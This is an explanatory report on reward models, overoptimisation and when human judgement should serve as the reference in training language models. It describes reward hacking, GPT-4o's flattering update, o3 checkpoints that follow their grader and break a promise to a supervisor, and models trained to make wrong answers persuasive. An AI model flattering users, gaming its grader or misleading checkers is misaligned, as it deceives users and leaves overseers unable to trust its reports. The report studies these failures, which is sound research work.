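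The developer can also use the same responses to measure how much scores differ among several responses to each prompt. These differences have to match differences in quality, since random scores can also vary widely. Shang and colleagues combined part of this information in a modified ranking accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make those responses more common. This measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiment used another reward model as the standard for quality, although the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the results.

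No known test of a scorer is therefore reliable enough to replace a check of the trained policy. A more direct test would be to do short training runs with two or three promising scorers and have people read the results. In the story-writing study, 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. A person who reads ten of these stories will notice the repetition at once, but a judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect it. People should therefore read a sample of each policy's responses to different prompts, as well as comparing responses in pairs.

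Xie and colleagues did include a human check, in which team members compared 100 responses from the untrained policy with 100 from the policy trained by the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained one 6 times, and were undecided on the rest. This is good evidence that the training worked. But nobody compared the policies trained by different probes, so the finding that the smaller probe produced the better policy still depends on GPT-4o.

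Such a comparison would not cost much. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, 400 human comparisons would take about 13 hours and cost roughly $670, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Detecting a preference as small as the 55% on Chatbot Arena would take more comparisons, but still far fewer judgements than scoring every response in a training run.

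## What happens when a model is trained hard against a stand-in?

Training against a stand-in usually improves a policy's responses at first. If training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but response quality levels off and often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and many treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

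### How selection finds the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response to a prompt, and the scorer is wrong about only one of them.

| Kind of response | How often the policy writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Good | 9% | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated | 1% | 0 | 3 |

This scorer would do well on a benchmark, correctly ranking 89% of random pairs in which the two responses are of different kinds. Now suppose a program draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

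| n | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of keeping an overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.96 | 1.52 | 15% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 1.05 | 47% |
| 256 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 92% |

Up to about 17 samples, the program mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones. After that, most batches already contain a good response, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of including an overrated one. The average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the problem. Reinforcement learning without a penalty also ends up producing overrated responses. Whenever the policy writes one, training makes that response more likely, until the policy writes little else.

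The harm an error does depends on which responses it affects. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every response's score does no harm, because their order stays the same. In the example, if the scorer gave the overrated response 1.5 instead of 3, that score would still be badly wrong, but any good response would score higher, so with enough samples the program would almost never keep the overrated one.

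As with program-checked rewards, random errors are less harmful than systematic ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, but quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the noise has a different shape or the scorer is systematically wrong about the responses it scores highest. They give length as an example of a systematic error. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model will keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it was trained on.

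The same thing can happen with reward models, model judges and program-checked rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves a policy towards responses that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

A developer can overoptimise without training the model. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process repeatedly revised a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task.

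### When people rated the over-trained policies

In the 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues tested this with human ratings. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Annotators then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references, and the researchers checked these judgements against the reward model's predictions.

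Policies that training had moved slightly away from the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As policies moved further away, their summaries got worse, and the reward model overestimated how often annotators would choose them. For the policies that had moved furthest, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

This is good evidence that overoptimisation lowers quality as judged by people, not only as scored by another model. But it comes from one task and one early reward model, and developers cannot use it to predict where quality will peak in another training run.

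### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Finding a general pattern takes far more measurements than people can easily supply, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained the stand-ins, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a policy against each stand-in, without a KL penalty in most runs, and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

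They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in the gold evaluator's score followed one formula when a program picked the best of n samples and another under reinforcement learning:

gain from best of n = d(a − b × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d(a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a sets how fast the gain grows at first and b sets how much the scorer's errors reduce it. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the first formula peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The policy is then no better than when it started, although the stand-in may score it far higher.

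With the same values, the second formula would not peak until d reached about 8,100, so b is not comparable between the two formulas. The table uses b = 0.3 for reinforcement learning to put both peaks on a similar scale. The values are only for illustration.

| d | KL divergence | Gain, best of n (b = 0.1) | Gain, reinforcement learning (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
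| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | −7.5 | 2.8 |

The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about d = 28. Gao and colleagues note that the curve's formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the new results well for up to 60,000. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 10, or a d of 3.2, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal stand-in scores instead of equal distances, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

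Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size, so a larger reward model let the early gains continue for longer but did not speed them up. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance.

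These experiments used a larger reward model, the gold evaluator, in place of human judgement, so the formulas describe how a small model departs from the model it imitates. The gold evaluator always labelled the response it scored higher as the winner, whereas people contradict each other. Gao and colleagues also note that human labels can differ from what people really want, which their set-up leaves out. The human ratings from 2020 rose and fell in the same way, which makes the general shape believable, but there is much less reason to expect the same values of a and b with human judgement.

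### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in which the best achievable gain grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

They treat training as a search for the best response. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and no method can learn from them which of the other responses are good. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random responses is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical one. In the simplest case, this limits the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third.

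To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained small reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which formula is better for this model. The results rule out gains proportional to the amount of data, which would explain only 57% of the variation.

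The theory also gives a rule for how far to train. The KL divergence a developer allows should grow with log M, so a policy should stay closer to its starting point if its reward model was trained on little data. The experiments selected from existing responses and used no human ratings, so the rule still needs testing in real training.

### Predicting the gain from mild optimisation

A developer would like to know how much a scorer will help before training against it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate this from a few hundred items that at least two people have rated. Their formula is

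gain in human rating = A × √KL + B × KL

Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, this equals d(A + B × d). It has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for the best of n samples, with B in place of −b.

The quantity A is √2 times the correlation between the score and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, A is about 0.7.

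B measures whether the gain speeds up or slows down as the program puts more weight on high-scoring items. It depends on how good the items with extreme scores are, with a correction for lopsided scores. If the highest-scoring items are worse than the overall trend predicts, B tends to be negative. Two scorers can have the same correlation with people's judgements, and so the same A, but different values of B.

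With A = 0.7 and B = −0.5, the predicted gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 is 0.22 − 0.05 = 0.17. Ignoring B would overstate the gain by almost a third.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. The table gives results at a KL divergence of 0.10. When they used one person's ratings as the score, they treated the other people's ratings as the truth.

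| Test | Average gain | Error using A only | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one person's ratings as the score | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o's ratings as the score | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, one person's ratings as the score | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, one person's ratings as the score | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The formula's predictions are good, but Choi and colleagues checked them only for very small changes, up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Picking the better of two samples usually produces a divergence of about 0.19. The tests also only reweighted existing texts. When the researchers trained a small model by direct preference optimisation, its estimated gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. Another reward model, not people, supplied the quality scores for that run.

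A negative B shows that the gain is beginning to slow near the starting point, but the curve could take almost any shape further out. With A = 0.7 and B = −0.5, the formula would peak at a KL divergence of 0.49 and return to zero at 1.96. Choi and colleagues explicitly reject using it to predict such a collapse. Their method can help a developer decide whether a scorer is worth using at all, but not when to stop a long training run.

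### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after changing the rewards used to train it. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

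The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

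Several checks missed the fault:

- Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- No test before release measured flattery specifically.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update.

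The user trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A policy that learns to win immediate approval will show an improvement on a test that measures immediate approval. The experts noticed something because they applied a different standard.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. The case also differs from Gao and colleagues' experiments because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came directly from users. Their immediate reactions were themselves a poor stand-in for what would be good for them, so the fault was not simply that a reward model had predicted people's choices badly.

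Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built a small simulation of this problem in which a model earned reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and for giving sceptical users sensible answers. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to raise this flawed reward. The rewritten instructions generally raised the reward but lowered a separate measure of good behaviour, and they often described the bad strategy openly. Deleting the passages that described it reduced the reward and improved behaviour.

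An edit like this is much easier than finding the same strategy among billions of parameters. However, the researchers had built the fault into the reward and told the editing model what to remove, whereas OpenAI's developers did not know before release to look for flattery.

### Models that follow the grader

A policy can exploit a scorer's errors without representing the scorer, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found signs that some models now act on what they have learned about their grader, the automatic process that scores them.

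This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader behave identically while the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then writes in the style its grader is supposed to reward, the model is following the grader over the user.

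The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, on average across 14 coding tests. When the invented documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed much less during training.

In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. In one set of documents, graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

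| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the grader was supposed to reward, even though its 9% would look reassuring in an ordinary honesty test.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tests. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. That is a reason to compare the two columns with each other rather than with the untreated model.

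Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

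### How well the remedies work

**Fresh human labels** have the most direct evidence behind them, since people preferred Ziegler and colleagues' policy 71% of the time when its reward model was continually retrained. In the example at the start of this section, a few new comparisons between overrated and ordinary responses would reveal the scorer's mistake.

Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels between rounds of training. They assume that a and b stay the same after each new round of labels and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting training over a total distance d into k equal rounds adds b × d × log k to the gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, one round of training to d = 10 gives a gain of 3.1, while two rounds of 5 give 2.6 each, or 5.2 in total. These gains are calculated, not measured, and the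 formula for k rounds must stop holding at some point, since otherwise a developer could increase the gain without limit by adding rounds.

New labels cannot correct for faulty judgements if the labels come from the same people answering the same question. More thumbs-up ratings would probably not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, because those ratings may have helped cause it. The developer would have to ask a different question or use different raters.

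The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did not improve the policy at any given distance. A stronger penalty only made the gold evaluator's score level off sooner, much as stopping training earlier would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Changing the penalty during training may work better than keeping it fixed. In experiments reported in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gradually weakening the penalty gave better results, and resetting it worked better still. At each reset, the current policy replaces the original model as the point from which the penalty measures distance. According to the paper, resetting works better because it keeps the policy near the good responses it has already found while still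 letting it improve.

Stopping early preserves the best policy reached so far, if someone can tell when quality has peaked. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a larger reward model to judge summaries and found that direct preference optimisation and similar methods peaked after using only 30% to 40% of the data.

The stand-in's score keeps rising during training, so it cannot show when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a scorer's errors. Stopping when the detector raised an alarm gave better results than using a KL penalty with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the test does not show whether people would have agreed. A developer can also decide when to stop by having people compare saved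 versions of the policy.

**Several scorers** help if they make different mistakes, as COMET and BLEU did in translation. If a second scorer correctly gives the overrated response a 0, and the program uses the lower of the two scores, that response never beats a good one. If the second scorer makes the same mistake, adding it changes nothing. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the language model they are built on, so reward models built on the same one are likely to share some errors. Two studies cited by Aouad and colleagues, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that groups of reward models reduce overoptimisation, though the second study's title includes the caveat that they "do not eliminate" it.

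Adding the scores protects less than taking the lower one, because a high score can offset a low one, as with rubric criteria. OpenAI added a thumbs-up reward to its other signals and believes it helped to weaken a better signal.

None of these studies measured whether the remedies stop a model from following its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that this tendency may be hard to train away. If developers penalise a model for breaking a promise, it may learn only that graders now reward honesty. The researchers recommend testing saved versions of the model for this tendency throughout training, because a finished model that follows its grader may pass the usual tests.

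## Why is human judgement still the reference, even where people judge badly?

When developers doubt an automatic score, they usually ask people to read the responses. Yet two people comparing the same responses often disagree, and users' ratings may have helped make GPT-4o too flattering.

Human judgement is still the reference for four main reasons. First, on some questions, developers want to measure what people would endorse. Second, finding a reward model's errors requires comparing it with something independent of it. Third, the people a model affects arguably have the right to decide how it should behave. Fourth, people have repeatedly noticed failures that automatic scores missed. These reasons are strong for judging the tone of a condolence letter but weak for checking the value of an integral, and none of them justifies trusting every two-minute rating.

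### Helpfulness, taste and values

A thermometer can show that a doctor is wrong about whether a patient has a fever, but no instrument can check whether a condolence letter is comforting independently of how people respond to it. If bereaved people find the letter cold, a model that rates it as comforting is wrong, however sophisticated it is.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that write messages for their users. Mentioning someone's illness can be kind or a betrayal, depending on what the people involved expect. An earlier training method searched each message for items on a fixed list. Tamber and colleagues instead had 599 people compare pairs of messages, mark whether each one revealed something sensitive or left out something necessary, and explain their answers. Pairs of annotators agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time,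 so people share these norms widely but not completely.

Individual people can judge badly. If the standard is what most people would endorse, a single annotator is a very small sample, and a model trained on thousands of judgements might predict the majority's view better than that annotator does. But the model would still be predicting people's verdicts, and only those verdicts could show that it was wrong.

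However, people do not always endorse on reflection what they rate highly at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,604 people. About half read about a conflict in which most people thought the main character was in the wrong, followed by an AI response that either took the character's side or did not. The others spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. The table shows how flattery changed the average answers.

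| Participants' answers | Conflict in a story | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they, or the character, were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |

People gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or make amends, so a policy trained on those ratings would learn to give such advice. But the participants answered straight after reading or talking, so their answers do not show what they would have thought of the advice a month later. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise.

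These results count against quick ratings more than against human judgement in general. Flattery is a fault because people who think about it do not want an adviser who takes their side whatever they have done. Developers could get closer to that considered view by asking users whether they would give the same advice to a friend, or by asking for another rating after users have acted on the advice. But someone has to decide how much reflection is enough and what information people should have, and those decisions partly determine the answer.

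### Checking a scorer against something independent

Suppose a scorer picks the wrong response in 20 of 100 comparisons, and a developer looks for its mistakes by checking its choices against a second scorer's. The table shows two possible second scorers, each also wrong 20 times.

| Second scorer | Mistakes shared with the first | Agreement with the first | First scorer's mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
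| Independent | 4 | 68% | 16 of 20 |
| Similar | 15 | 90% | 5 of 20 |

The similar scorer is just as accurate but exposes less than a third as many mistakes. Its 90% agreement with the first scorer can be misleading, because it includes 15 comparisons that both get wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), warns that errors become more correlated as rewards depend less on independent evidence.

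People can supply some of that evidence. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, more full of jargon or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The choices of reward models and model judges differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Model judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

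Adding another model judge would not reliably have revealed these errors. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, when a judge picked a winner in a comparison that people had called a tie, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The preference for length was 11.3 percentage points stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in people, and 9.9 points stronger in a large Llama model, so these two judges would often make the same mistakes. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did.

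This argument is a reason to use independent evidence, which does not have to come from people. New annotators are not fully independent of a reward model trained on human choices, because they will tend to reward the same faults as the earlier annotators did. A software test or a laboratory measurement may be more independent.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Annotators reward some faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer response. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two responses used a list or similar formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who checked comments sentence by sentence agreed with a human's about as often as with an AI's, but overall 43.9% preferred the AI's set and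 23.4% the human's. The paper attributes the difference to style and structure.

Experts, at least, do not judge by length alone. In Yang and colleagues' study, the response that was meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, but the lawyers chose it only about two-thirds of the time.

A confident tone can hide factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, but that figure alone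 can't show whether confidence made responses seem better or quality made them seem more confident.

People's judgements also depend on where they think a text came from. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels naming a human or an AI as the source of faulty arguments biased people's judgements more than language models'. But the models remained highly confident even about fallacious comments.

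The evidence on whether people prefer responses that agree with them is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of people's choices. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the question at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three collections of human comparisons. They had a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model had matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of test examples.

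| Collection | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favoured agreement in all three collections, but only weakly, and often when the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was much more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was slightly more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. So human judgement does not always favour flattery. The preference for it may be strongest when people judge responses to their own questions, which would fit Cheng and colleagues' results,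 but the three collections differ in too many ways to be sure.

Replacing human judges with a model would not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when they trained it against rubrics that de-emphasised those values. They had selected values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

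### Persuasive wrong answers

Most worryingly, training against human approval may teach a model to deceive the people who check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to argue for their answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models' accuracy hardly changed. In a programming task, people had ten minutes and could run the code, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

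The result attracted a lot of attention, but the most detailed attempt to repeat it failed. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the stories at all. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by sounding correct.

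When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made smaller corrections, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the stories still cut short, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the full stories accounted for most of the gain. They re-ran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges.

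Wen and colleagues' measurements show that people in a hurry can accept a well-argued wrong answer, but the measurements are poor evidence that ordinary training makes models better at producing such answers. Ordinary training could still push models toward such answers wherever people cannot tell whether a response is right, because a reward model trained on their choices will have learned little about correctness.

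### Who has the right to decide

Even if a model judge predicted people's values perfectly, the people who have to live with a widely used assistant could reasonably want a say in its standards, including the chance to change their minds. Similarly, most people would object to cancelling an election even if a model could predict exactly how every citizen would vote, because voting gives citizens authority over the result as well as recording their opinions.

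Paid annotation gives people very little say, because developers choose the annotators, write the instructions and decide how to combine the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections that gave quite different pictures of what people want when a user is wrong, and they suggest drawing on more representative groups of annotators. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the annotators from the effects of the instructions and prompts, but developers choose all three.

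User ratings also leave out the people a response is about. Cheng and colleagues' experiments all involved a quarrel between the user and someone else. The flattering model was less likely to mention that other person or consider their point of view, and the other person could not rate the response. Similarly, a user may be delighted with a message that reveals a friend's illness.

The argument from authority is therefore sound for questions of shared values, but it supports a fair process more than it supports human scoring. The contractors who compare responses do useful work, but they were not elected to settle those questions. People can exercise authority by setting goals, writing or approving principles, and commissioning independent audits, while a model applies the agreed standard to millions of responses.

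### Do model judges already surpass people?

The practical case for human judgement is that people have caught some of the errors made by its stand-ins. Annotators disliked the over-trained summaries that a reward model scored highly, and expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. But we can't estimate what share of these errors people catch, because the failures they didn't notice are missing from the record. On difficult factual work, models might now catch more than people do.

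Several studies have reported that model judges match or beat people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a result can arise from the way researchers measure agreement. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, measure how well the judge matches it, and compare that figure with how well individual people match each other.

It is unfair to compare a model's agreement with a combined label to two people's agreement with each other. Suppose personal errors vary as much as true quality, so two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5. One person's rating would have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of five other people's ratings, because averaging cancels much of their error. A model judge exactly as good as a person would also score about 0.65 against the combined label, and would therefore appear better than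 people.

A fair comparison tests a person in the same way as the judge. On three software benchmarks, He and colleagues held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person matched the combined rating of the others. For the judge, they used the best one from each original study. The table gives the main results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| What people rated | People with each other | Held-out person with the rest | Model judge with everyone |
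|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of code summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Whether a note explains what changed in the code | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Whether a note explains why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| How readable the code is | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge seems to beat people in the last two rows if we compare it with the first column of figures, but it falls behind the second column. It scored below the held-out person on all three benchmarks, although the readability gap could be due to chance.

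GPT-4-turbo also appeared to beat people on the summaries whose content raters disagreed about most. Its agreement with the combined label was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. But the researchers chose these summaries because the raters disagreed about them, so the raters were bound to do badly. To test this, He and colleagues put one rater in the judge's place and selected disputed items by how much the other two disagreed. That rater also came out ahead of the other two, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same items was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

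Newer models did not consistently improve on the original judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored below the held-out person in nearly every comparison over all items. The main exception was readability, where two systems that combine several model judges' verdicts scored 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for people. These differences were within the margin of error, but the better system's lead was statistically significant in a stricter check. Stronger models have appeared since, so the ranking may be out of date.

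Any test of this kind is also limited because it measures how well a judge agrees with people. A judge that noticed a real flaw that all the raters had missed would lose marks for it. He and colleagues' results refute some claims that models have surpassed people, but their method could not have confirmed that a model was more accurate than people. To confirm that, researchers need questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's rating.

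### When the model corrects the experts

Theoretical physics has questions like that. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of the subject. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Each had a numerical answer that is hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, got 49 right.

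The model at first seemed to have done worse, because the researchers marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases. A developer who had used the original answer key as a reward would have penalized the model for correct answers.

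That is strong evidence against treating experts as the final reference for calculations. The dispute ended when the experts went through the calculation again, found the mistake and changed their minds. They did not defer to the model, and the researchers did not take a vote. The reference was the physics, which a person or a model could use equally well.

However, the researchers rechecked only the problems where the model and the key disagreed, so they would have missed any error that both had made. The result also does not apply to models in general. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21, so a developer who sided with a weaker model over the experts would usually have been wrong.

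A model can be good at calculation and still be a poor judge of which calculations are worth doing. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and, when they propose new ones, dwell on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers base this on experience rather than measurement, and they do not claim that the shortcoming will last. But even if models develop excellent taste, physicists would have to recognise it, and at present they can only do so by judging the problems or waiting to see where they lead.

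### A different reference for each kind of question

The case for human judgement depends on the question, so the best reference does too.

| Kind of question | Example | Best reference |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Is this integral correct? | A proof, test, measurement or calculation that others can repeat |
| Expert craft | Is this contract well drafted? | Several experts with enough time, plus practical results where they exist |
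| Personal taste | Is this the kind of poem I wanted? | The person who asked, preferably after some reflection |
| Shared values | Should an assistant reveal a friend's illness? | A broad group of those affected, with their disagreements recorded |

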